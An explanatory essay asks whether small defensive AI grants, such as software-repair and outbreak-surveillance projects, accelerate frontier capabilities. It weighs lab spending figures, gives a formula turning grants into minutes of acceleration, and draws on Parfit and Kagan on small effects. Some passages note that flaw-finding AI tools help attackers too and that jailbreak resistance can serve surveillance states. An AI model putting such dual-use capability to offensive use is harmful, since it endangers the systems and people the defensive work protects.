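# Can small defensive AI projects advance frontier AI capabilities?

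## What is the argument that small defensive projects cannot advance AI capabilities?

A defensive AI project uses artificial intelligence to protect people or systems from attack, accident or misuse. In some projects, an AI system searches a program's code for mistakes that an intruder could exploit, then writes and tests a repair. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run a $29.5 million competition in AI for cybersecurity, according to Granted's *AI Grants for Cybersecurity Research* (2026). Other projects protect against disease. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, describes screening systems that could stop someone from synthesising a new pandemic virus, and surveillance that could detect an outbreak early enough to contain it.

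Many defensive projects run on a few million dollars or less. They often build on models from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Konwinski (2026) writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the total cost of training one new frontier model reaches into the billions of dollars, and a few closed labs now hold the largest computing clusters and many of the best researchers.

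People who fund defensive work worry that a project might also improve general capability, which is how well AI models perform across many tasks rather than in one application. When this happens as a side effect of safety or defensive work, the gain is called a capability externality. Funders also worry that a project might improve offensive capability, which is what attackers can do with the AI available to them. One common reply, the budget-share argument, is that a grant of a few million dollars cannot matter when frontier labs spend billions.

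### Why the order of inventions matters to a funder

Many of the funders who have this worry follow a strategy called differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed. It means developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* quotes a later paper by Sandberg, Dafoe and others that suggests delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing "risk-reducing defensive, safety, or substitute technologies". A substitute does the same job with less harm, such as a taser instead of a gun.

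A closely related idea is d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies the idea to biological, physical, digital and informational defence, and adds the condition that protection should not depend on giving more power to a central authority. He puts more weight on speeding up defence than on slowing down offence. A version called def/acc has entered policy debate in Britain, though Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, complains that nobody had gone beyond slogans to specify what the government should do.

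All of these strategies depend on timing. Suppose a grant makes a software-repair tool arrive six months earlier than it otherwise would, but a side effect of the grant also gives attackers a better tool for breaking into that software one month earlier. Defenders still gain five months. More generally, if a grant brings the protection forward by *a* months and the danger forward by *b* months, defenders gain *a* − *b* months, and they lose time if *b* is larger. Both *a* and *b* measure how much earlier a given level of capability arrives than it would have without the project.

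Put this way, the budget-share argument is a claim that *b* is close enough to zero to ignore. How close it needs to be depends on the situation. Forethought points out that when AI is moving fast, even a small speed-up could change whether a risky capability or its remedy arrives first. That is a reason to fund defence, but it also means that a small *b* could matter. The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling was that if AI as able as people is perhaps three years away, accelerating good technologies will not be enough, and somebody must also slow the dangerous ones. A funder who agrees will be concerned about losing even a month.

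### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Frontier labs together spend many billions of dollars a year on making AI models more capable.
2. A defensive project spends a few million dollars.
3. The project's budget is therefore a negligible share of the money behind AI progress.
4. A project's effect on general capability is proportional to its share of that money.
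5. Therefore the project's effect on general capability is negligible.

The short version of the argument is that a few million cannot matter next to billions. This skips the fourth line, proportionality, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

Nobody seriously disputes the first three lines. A rough estimate by akrolsmir, the head of the funding platform Manifund, put spending on AI development in 2025 at about a thousand times spending on AI safety, and a single project is a small part of the smaller sum. The assumption that a project's effect is proportional to its spending is harder to assess. It is roughly true of computing power, since ten times the money buys roughly ten times the chips, but the value of an idea has no fixed relation to the cost of finding it. A project's share of spending can also overstate its effect. For example, a project that spends most of its grant on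 collecting and sequencing wastewater samples does not improve AI models at all.

The argument does not require a project's influence to be exactly proportional to its budget. If a project received a $5 million grant and frontier spending were $50 billion, the project's share would be one part in ten thousand. Even if it were ten times as effective per dollar as a frontier lab, its contribution would be only a tenth of one per cent. A critic who claims a large effect has to explain how a project could have hundreds or thousands of times the influence that its budget suggests. That is a demanding standard, but some projects may meet it.

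Experienced funders do not always expect a grant's effects to be proportional to its size. In 2017 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. It expected the main benefits to come from the partnership "rather than simply from contributing funding", because its executive director would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grant was general support for a frontier lab, so it is not an example of a defensive project, but it shows a funder paying for influence over other people's much larger resources. Premise 4 does not account for this kind of influence.

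### Who holds this view

The five-line argument above is assembled from parts, and no published source seems to set it out in full. The nearest statement comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who worked from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF began largely as safety research and later became a standard part of commercial chatbots, and critics have accused its developers of speeding up the field. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a rebuttal, quotes Christiano's expectation that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress".

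Christiano gives three reasons for this: safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in the field, they are not trying to accelerate it, and adding people who work at the same time brings diminishing returns. This reasoning resembles the budget-share argument, but Christiano counts people rather than dollars and is writing about safety research, not defensive applications. Christiano's claim is also weaker, because it is a starting expectation that the details of a particular case can overturn. The five-line version has no such exception, so a funder who hears only that version may not think to look at the details.

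Christiano also argues that other people would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. This argument from replaceability doesn't depend on size, since projects of any size can be replaceable or irreplaceable. A contributor to the discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* applies similar reasoning to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Frontier labs may already have such tests, in which case publishing another one informs the public without helping the labs much.

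In reply to Christiano, one commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guesses that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and credits most of its success to RLHF. If that guess is even roughly right, the effect was far out of proportion to the research budget. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* responds more generally that small gains made early will compound, and that if every safety researcher dismissed the difference their own project makes, given everything else going on, those differences would add up.

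A commenter on that essay used an equation to show that the compounding point is weaker than it sounds. If capability *C* grows exponentially, so that d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, a sudden proportional gain of *g* raises the whole later curve, and the absolute difference keeps growing. But the gain brings every later level of capability forward by the same fixed time, ln(1 + *g*)/*k*, which is how long the rest of the field would have needed to make that gain itself. If capability doubles every year, a gain of 1 per cent puts the field about five days ahead, and the lead is still about five days ten years later. Another commenter thought that a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising, might give a different answer, but nobody in the exchange worked that case through.

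Whether small projects add up to a large effect depends on premise 4. If effects were proportional to money, all AI safety spending in 2025, at a thousandth of development spending, would have contributed about a tenth of one per cent of capabilities progress. Small projects are alarming in combination only if some have effects far out of proportion to their budgets.

### What Forethought's appendix claims

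For funders who need an answer about AI applications in particular, the most useful text is the first appendix in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). In it, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who favour accelerating helpful applications of AI, ask whether doing so might speed up AI progress as a whole.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's answer depends on the application. Some applications, such as automated negotiation tools, seem peripheral to core AI progress. They could affect the general AI timeline only by adding to excitement and investment, which would shorten it, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which would lengthen it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt judge the net effect "likely to be very small". Other applications might have "nontrivial impacts" if they succeed. Their example is automating research, because a system that automates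 research in one area may help to automate it in another. In those cases, they would weigh the benefit of having the application sooner against the benefit of the extra time the world would have to prepare without it.

The appendix's reasoning does not depend on the size of a project's budget, so citing it for the claim that small projects are harmless is a misreading. By its logic, a $20 million system for spotting outbreaks could be of less concern than a $1 million system that designs and runs machine-learning experiments. Forethought's list of promising applications includes automating AI safety research, which is a concern by the same reasoning.

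Of the two examples at the start of this section, outbreak surveillance looks peripheral, since better detection of a virus in sewage does little to improve a language model. Software repair is harder to classify. It requires AI that can work through a large body of code, form a hypothesis, test it and correct its own mistakes, and a lab trying to automate its own research wants much the same abilities. A project that only applies an existing model to old code is probably peripheral, but one that develops a new way of training models to write code may not be.

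### Frontier progress and help for attackers

The budget-share argument also tends to conflate whether a project advances general capability at the frontier with whether it raises offensive capability in one domain, such as cyberattack. Comparing a grant with frontier spending is relevant only to the first question.

A small defensive project could help attackers without advancing frontier capabilities. An attacker may need only a working tool, a dataset, or a set of instructions that gets more out of a model they already have. For example, a system that finds flaws in software will find them for anyone who runs it. Spending on applying AI to one narrow kind of attack may be only a few million dollars a year, so a grant of the same size would be a large share of it. Even if a project's effect is proportional to its share of spending, a small project could make a real difference there.

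The same reasoning explains why a small grant can be worth making. If a few million dollars could never change anything in AI, it could not help defenders either. Forethought expects that outside money could speed up the most commercially attractive applications by only weeks or months, but that applications with weak market incentives might arrive many months or even years sooner. Money has the most effect where few others are spending, so a grant in a neglected area of security may greatly help both defenders and attackers.

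Frontier labs already restrict who can use a model without changing what it can do. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in 2026 Anthropic limited access to a model with strong cyber abilities to a small group, while OpenAI gave qualifying defenders graded access to a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. This protection may not last. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so a gain in general capability can become a gain in offensive capability after a delay.

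Defensive tools can also do harm without helping any attacker. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of research that makes AI models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their restrictions). A dictator who monitors citizens with AI would benefit from a model that dissidents cannot trick. The size of the grant does not affect that risk either.

### Three objections

The main objections to the budget-share argument are that a project's effects need not be proportional to its budget. A cheap project can find a technique that every frontier lab adopts. The small grant then produces algorithmic progress (better methods that give the same performance for less computing power) across all of the labs' spending. An open release of a project's code, data, methods or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) lets anyone use them, including attackers. A small project can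 also change what frontier labs choose to work on. *Measuring is not enough anymore* contends that published measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete have already done this.

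## How much do frontier labs and defensive projects spend?

The budget-share argument compares a grant with what frontier labs spend, and both amounts are hard to determine from published figures. A lab's accounts mix research spending with the cost of running a widely used product. The largest sum a lab announced for defensive work in 2026 was mostly a discount on its own models.

### Research spending at OpenAI and Anthropic

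OpenAI has the most useful published figure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relays Financial Times reporting that the company spent $34 billion in 2025. About $19 billion of that went on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. Most of the remaining $9 billion (approximately) paid for the infrastructure and staff that keep the models running. A $5 million grant spent entirely in one year would be about 1/3,800 of OpenAI's research and development spending.

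There is no equally clean number for 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports projected cash burn of $45 billion for the year and another $40 billion for 2027. Cash burn is the money a company pays out minus the money it takes in, so it leaves out research covered by customers' payments and includes a lot of spending unrelated to research. The projection is good evidence that OpenAI's spending is rising fast, but it doesn't show how much the company spends on research.

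Anthropic's figures come from its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. These categories don't separate research from other spending. Personnel includes lawyers as well as the people who train models, and compute includes answering customers' requests as well as training. The total of $12.1 billion is therefore a rough upper limit on research spending for those six months.

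Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, has tried to estimate how much of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research rather than to running models for customers. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year, which Epoch AI treats as research compute. It also reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 per cent, which implies that running the models for customers cost roughly $2.7 billion. On these numbers, about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending went to research. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because they rest on second-hand accounts of projections that the company made near the end of the year.

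Applying the 2025 split to the first half of 2026 would put research compute at about $5.4 billion, but the research share could be well above or below 60 per cent. If serving customers still cost 60 per cent of revenue, as in 2025, Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in that half would have required $9.8 billion of compute, more than the company spent on compute for all purposes. Serving customers must have become cheaper relative to revenue, but the accounts do not show by how much.

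Research's share of compute spending also differs a lot between companies. Epoch AI's figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from the financial documents both published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Research took about 79 per cent of MiniMax's compute spending in the first nine months of 2025, and about 95 per cent of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. Both companies had little revenue, so they had few customers to serve.

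### Why data-centre investment is the wrong denominator

The biggest figures in the news are for data centres. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. A week earlier, before the company had published a total, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a much lower figure.

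A grant looks about 47 times smaller when divided by $895 billion than when divided by OpenAI's $19 billion. Using the larger figure is unjustified for two reasons.

The first is that much of the capacity will serve customers. Usage-based sales, where customers pay for what they use, brought in 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and serving those customers requires chips. Their payments also fund research, so the chips contribute to progress indirectly. But the research budget already includes the money the lab spends on research, so counting the data centre as well would count that money twice.

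The second is timing, because a commitment is a promise to pay in future years, sometimes for capacity that the company never uses. Franzen describes a single five-year equipment lease of about $125.2 billion. A grant that a project spends over two years should be compared with two years of research spending rather than twenty years of rent.

Some other headline figures are worse measures of research spending. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of this came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, mainly because the company's valuation had risen. Its operating loss, which is closer to what people usually mean by a loss, was $693 million. Even operating expenses include items that don't pay for research. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports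 that they reached $17.5 billion that quarter, including a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

### Why research spending is only approximate

Reported research spending is the right kind of figure for this comparison, but it is imprecise. Companies decide what counts as research and development, and they can include product work that doesn't advance general capability. The totals may also include non-cash items such as employee stock awards, which Epoch AI keeps in its figures.

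A lab can also spend more because prices are higher, without getting more compute. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of that quarter's compute under short-term contracts, and says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year deals. Some of the rise in spending therefore reflects a higher price per chip-hour rather than a larger research effort.

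Any total for frontier research spending is partly a guess. OpenAI's $19 billion and the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training add up to about $23 billion for 2025, which excludes Anthropic's research salaries, Google DeepMind and every other developer. OpenAI and Anthropic then spent much more in 2026. The previous section's example of $50 billion a year is a reasonable round number for 2026, and may well be too low. For a funder checking for harm, an underestimate is the safer error because it overstates the grant's share of the total.

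No company reports the figure that matters for offensive capability, which is spending on AI for one particular kind of attack.

### What a grant for defensive work looks like

Most grants from public and philanthropic funders are between a hundred thousand and a few million dollars. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds research, opened a £15 million fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, with grants of up to £1 million each. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research, which it planned to divide among many projects in 21 research areas. Both programmes fund safety research in general, so they are a better guide to the usual size of a grant than to how much money goes to defensive applications.

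DARPA's $29.5 million AI Cyber Challenge is closer to the subject, because its entrants built systems that find and repair software flaws. DARPA paid $1 million to each of seven small businesses at the start and $2 million to each of seven semi-finalists in 2024. The three winners shared $8.5 million in 2025, with $4 million going to the first. A small business that won the largest prize at every stage would have received $7 million of the $29.5 million over about two years.

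Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill works out to about $4.5 million an hour, so a $5 million grant would have covered a little over an hour of that compute.

Much larger philanthropic sums now exist, but they are not all for defence. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, pledged $1 billion in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the money will support life science and health research and efforts to soften AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially that of children. The pledge follows an earlier commitment of $25 billion to similar causes. The foundation's board chair, Bret Taylor, also spoke of helping to make society resilient as AI advances, so some of the money may reach defensive projects. But a funder cannot count the full billion as defensive spending, because a grant for disease research may protect nobody from attack or misuse.

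### Daybreak and Project Glasswing

The claim that defensive projects spend a few million dollars no longer holds for frontier labs' own programmes. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes Daybreak, which OpenAI launched in May 2026 to give approved defenders access to its models and its coding assistant, Codex, for security work. Since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers mainline models for common defensive tasks, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive work.

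In September OpenAI added $1 billion for organisations with few resources. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. They can use the models to review old code, confirm suspected flaws, and develop and test fixes. OpenAI wants recipients to use the full $1 billion within six months, which would be by early March 2027, so the figure is a target rather than a record of money spent.

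By size alone, this would be a serious exception to the budget-share argument. OpenAI's research spending in 2025 ran at about $9.5 billion per half-year, so $1 billion in six months is more than a tenth of it. If OpenAI were spending that money on new training methods, the budget would be too large to dismiss the effect on general capability as negligible.

But this money helps defenders use OpenAI's models rather than funding the development of new ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the billion as credit against OpenAI's own products. The company's announcement also counts training, technical support and partnerships in the total, without a breakdown. A water utility that spends its credits is running a model OpenAI has already trained, which doesn't make the model more capable. The specialised models in Daybreak Red did take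 research to build, but the billion pays for access to them.

The credits also probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. If running the models costs 60 per cent of the list price, as Epoch AI's figures imply for Anthropic in 2025, $1 billion of credits at list price would cost OpenAI about $600 million. Nor does OpenAI lose a sale when it gives credits to a small utility that could never have afforded the product. Similarly, OpenAI offers every verified government body Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price, but it would be odd to count the discount as spending on defence in the way that a salary or a chip is.

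Anthropic's Project Glasswing takes a similar form. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 initial partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released generally, and they began scanning their own code with it. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, when Anthropic was expanding the project. In October the company merged it with another access programme into three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

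Besides access, the follow-on programme, Anthropic's Cyber Mission, pays for engineers to work on site with the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and for free security scans of open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). The company conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, because partners find flaws more easily than they can verify and repair them. Helping a utility install a repair is useful, but it seems unlikely to improve a language model.

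A small project's cash budget can understate what it can do if it also receives in-kind support. An open-source group with a $200,000 grant, for example, may also have free credits from a lab. A fair comparison would count those credits at roughly what they cost to provide, and then include only the share of the total that goes into developing new methods. For many projects, that share will be far less than the budget.

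The table sets the main sums side by side. The rows differ in period and in kind, so they should not be added together.

| Item | Sum | Period | What it buys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research and development | About $19 billion | 2025 | Research and development, including some product work | Stan, from the Financial Times |
| OpenAI, projected cash burn | $45 billion | 2026 | No single thing: cash paid out minus cash taken in | The Information |
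| Anthropic, research compute | $4.1 billion | 2025 | Training models | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | First half of 2026 | Research and service to customers | Franzen, from the S-1 |
| Anthropic, personnel | $3.15 billion | First half of 2026 | Staff of all kinds | Franzen, from the S-1 |
| Anthropic, commitments and leases | $895.4 billion | About two decades | Future compute and infrastructure | Rijo, from the amended S-1 |
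| DARPA, AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million | 2023 to 2025 | Prizes for systems that find and repair flaws | Granted |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Six months from September 2026 | Subsidised access to existing models, training and support | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | In kind | From April 2026 | Access to Claude Mythos Preview | Davison |

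## How far would a grant move the frontier if only money counted?

A funder can convert a grant's share of frontier spending into a length of time, which is easier to weigh against the benefit of the defensive work. The calculation covers only the work the grant pays for, not anything labs copy from the project or any change in what they choose to do.

### From dollars to minutes

Suppose frontier labs spend *S* dollars a year on research, and the rate of progress is proportional to *S* to the power λ (lambda). Doubling the rate of progress then takes twice the spending if λ is 1, and four times the spending if λ is 0.5.

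A defensive project now receives a grant of *g* dollars. Let φ (phi) be the share of its work that is relevant to general capability. This would be close to 0 for collecting wastewater samples, and perhaps close to 1 for developing a new way to train models to write code. Let *q* be the progress from a dollar of this work divided by the progress from an extra dollar at a lab. The project then has the same effect on progress as an extra φ*qg* dollars of lab spending.

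If the project spends the grant within a year, the rate of progress that year is proportional to (*S* + φ*qg*)^λ instead of *S*^λ. For a small grant, the proportional increase is very close to λφ*qg*/*S*. A field that moves 1 per cent faster for a year ends up 1 per cent of a year ahead, so:

time brought forward ≈ λ × φ × *q* × *g* / *S* years

Spreading the grant over two years halves the speed-up but doubles how long it lasts, so the total stays the same if lab spending stays constant.

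OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to the figures that Stan relayed. If λ, φ and *q* all equal 1, a $1 million grant brings the frontier forward by 1/19,000 of a year, or about 28 minutes. If λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, it brings the frontier forward by a twentieth of that, or under a minute and a half. Both estimates are probably too high because $19 billion is only one lab's spending.

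| Grant | *S* per year | λ | φ | *q* | Time brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $19 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28 minutes |
| $1 million | $19 billion | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 21 minutes |
| $1 million | $19 billion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 minutes |
| $1 million | $50 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.5 minutes |
| $5 million | $19 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| $1 million | $19 billion | 1 | 1 | 364 | 1 week |

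Only *q* could make the effect of a $1 million grant much larger than 28 minutes. φ is a share, so it cannot exceed 1, and economists who model AI research usually take λ to be 1 or less. The project would need a *q* of about 360 to bring the frontier forward by a week, so its $1 million would have to achieve as much as $360 million of extra spending at OpenAI. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, it would need a *q* of about 7,300.

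### Why effect might follow spending

Economic theory gives a reason to expect effects to be proportional to spending, at least inside a single lab. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a standard result about firms that minimise their costs. If the last dollar spent on researchers produces more progress than the last dollar spent on chips, the lab should move money from chips to researchers until the last dollar spent on each produces the same progress. At that point, increasing any input by 1 per cent increases research output by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. If salaries are a third of the budget, 1 per cent more researchers produces a third of 1 per cent more research.

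This supports the budget-share argument only up to a point, because the argument requires somebody who controls the whole budget and can compare the returns on each part of it. Nobody moves money between OpenAI and a small charity's project like that. Cunningham and colleagues also note that if a firm is not minimising its costs, its spending shares reflect only what it believes about the returns, and a lab can't have a belief about the value of a technique that nobody has thought of yet. Proportionality is therefore a sensible starting assumption for ordinary work (with *q* near 1), but it may not hold for a particular project.

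### Diminishing returns to research

The λ in the formula comes from a standard equation in the economics of innovation. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = θ × *I*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is the research input, such as spending or the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The equation allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If β is above zero, progress gets harder as technology improves, because each idea can be found only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives removing duplicated text from training data as an example of an easy gain that AI research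 has already used up.

The estimate in minutes depends on λ but not on β. When ideas get harder to find, a given advance costs both the project and the labs more, so the time the labs would have needed to make the same advance does not change.

Nobody knows λ precisely. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes λ = 3/4. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes in one scenario that quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the speed of research, which corresponds to λ = 0.5.

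It is so hard to measure partly because historical data mostly show the ratio of λ to β. If research spending has grown quickly while progress has stayed steady, the cause could be duplication or harder problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate of β = 3.1 for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, which assumes λ = 1. With λ = 3/4, the same growth rates would imply a β of about 2.3.

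A further complication in AI is that computing power and software improved together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some of the progress researchers attribute to better software may have come from more computing power, which would make the estimated returns to research too high. Erdil and colleagues found that in many fields, no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming λ = 0, meaning that extra input has no effect.

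This uncertainty matters little to a funder who wants an upper limit, because setting λ to 1 gives the largest effect. It is harder to tell whether *q* is also near 1. It could be somewhat higher because, when labs spend heavily, some of each extra dollar goes to higher prices for the same chips and staff, and the next researcher they hire may be less productive than their average one. A small team working on a neglected idea is also less likely to repeat work others are doing. These advantages might raise *q* to 2 or 5, but they seem unlikely to raise it to 360.

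A *q* in the hundreds would probably require a discovery. The Jones equation describes smooth progress, but actual progress sometimes jumps. Erdil and colleagues show that the efficiency of the open-source chess program Stockfish rose steadily for years, then jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. The equation can give a reasonable average for typical grants but be badly wrong about the rare project that causes a jump.

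### The lead shrinks as labs grow

The time gained from a grant may later be lost. A commenter countered the compounding argument with an exponential example in which the time gained from a project stayed the same forever, but the example assumed a fixed growth rate and no growth in research budgets.

In Tadepalli's version of the Jones equation, the level of technology depends on all the research done so far, after allowing for duplication. A grant adds a fixed amount to that total. Labs with larger budgets can add the same amount in less time, so the grant advances the frontier by fewer minutes. If research input grows by a factor of *m*, this lead shrinks by a factor of *m*^λ.

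In the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in 18 months. With λ = 0.5, the value of a $1 million grant would fall from 14 minutes to about five over that period. A funder worried about a dangerous capability several years away can therefore discount the effect of this year's grant, as long as lab spending keeps growing.

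### Whether a small effect can be ignored

Even if the estimate of 28 minutes is right, the budget-share argument relies on an inference from "very small" to "negligible", and philosophers have spent decades examining what is wrong with that step.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described five mistakes in "moral mathematics". One is crediting each person in a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. The other four are ignoring small chances, very small effects on many people, imperceptible effects on many people, and the combined effects of sets of acts.

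*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) gives an example of the mistake about shares. Five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person seems to have done better by joining than by going elsewhere to save one person who will otherwise die. But the fifth person saved nobody by joining. What matters is the difference each person makes, given what the others do.

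A funder can use the budget-share argument to predict how much difference a project will make, and the prediction may be good. It would be a mistake to keep using the project's share of spending after learning something more direct about the project, such as that it has found a much cheaper way to train models.

The mistake about small chances is more relevant. Parfit considers an American voter with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. Because the result affects 200 million people, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gives up to vote. Nuclear engineers also cannot ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will cause a catastrophe, because with many reactors and many components, the world would soon run that risk a million times.

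Suppose, for illustration, that having one year less to prepare for advanced AI would raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. A grant that brought AI forward by 28 minutes would then raise the chance by about one in 1.9 million. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 4,200 lives. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, the loss would be about 210 lives. Someone who thinks earlier AI would save lives on balance would count this as a gain instead. Either way, the effect isn't negligible just because the time is less than half an hour.

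The same calculation applies to the benefit. If the project's defensive work reduces the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in 1.9 million, the grant reduces the risk overall. Any project that is useful against a pandemic seems likely to do this easily. A funder could reasonably approve the grant because its benefit is larger than the risk it adds, but not because that risk rounds to zero.

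### Thresholds and slack

AI progress reaches the world in steps, when labs release new models. Someone might therefore argue that 28 minutes cannot matter, because no lab would release a model half an hour earlier.

Kagan answers this kind of objection with an example about buying chicken. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens. The expected effect is therefore one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher replaced them one at a time.

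Suppose a lab releases models only on the first of each month. A project that makes a model ready 28 minutes sooner will almost always leave the release date unchanged. But there is about a 1 in 1,560 chance that the model meets a deadline it would otherwise have missed and is released a month earlier. On average, the project still brings the release forward by 28 minutes.

Kagan allows an exception for a buyer with better information. If someone knows that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day, one more purchase cannot trigger an order. The philosopher Mark Budolfson argues against Kagan's and others' appeal to expected consequences in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018). *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains Budolfson's point that a shopper may learn about slack in the supply chain and become confident that one purchase is far from any threshold.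 The average effect of a purchase would then overstate the effect of that shopper's purchase.

Julia Nefsky is more sceptical of expected value in general. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) describes cases where enough people making a choice could prevent serious harm, yet no one person's choice seems to make a difference. Nefsky had already replied to Kagan on this in 2011. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Nefsky doubts the expected value approach because it offers each person only a tiny chance of mattering, or a chance of making only a tiny difference. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the calculation by arguing that if a group's choices add up to a large harm, either many choices each do a little harm or a few do a lot, and the expected harm is much the same either way.

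The objection about slack is the more useful one for funders, because they can look for evidence of slack. If a lab can't release its next model until a data centre opens, getting a software improvement 28 minutes sooner may not affect the release. The effect could also be larger than average, if the lab is stuck on the problem the project solves. Without evidence of either, the average is the best available estimate.

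### Adding up a thousand grants

If every factor were 1, a thousand grants of $1 million in the same year would bring the frontier forward by about 19 days. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, they would bring it forward by about 23 hours. A funder who thinks human-level AI might be three years away would probably not consider 19 days trivial.

The benefits also add up, but a thousand grants can still leave defenders worse off if each grant speeds up a different protection while all of them advance the same frontier. Suppose that every grant brings its own protection forward by a week. With one grant, defenders gain a week and lose 28 minutes. But if all the dangers depend on general capability, the thousand grants together bring every danger forward by 19 days. Defenders gain seven days on each protection and lose 19, so they end up 12 days worse off.

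The calculation for a single grant was wrong because it counted the 28 minutes only once. The grant also took 28 minutes from each of the other 999 protections. Similarly, in Parfit's Commuter's Dilemma, a driver who takes the car instead of the bus saves some time but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. Because each driver can dismiss those two seconds, they all drive and all arrive late for work.

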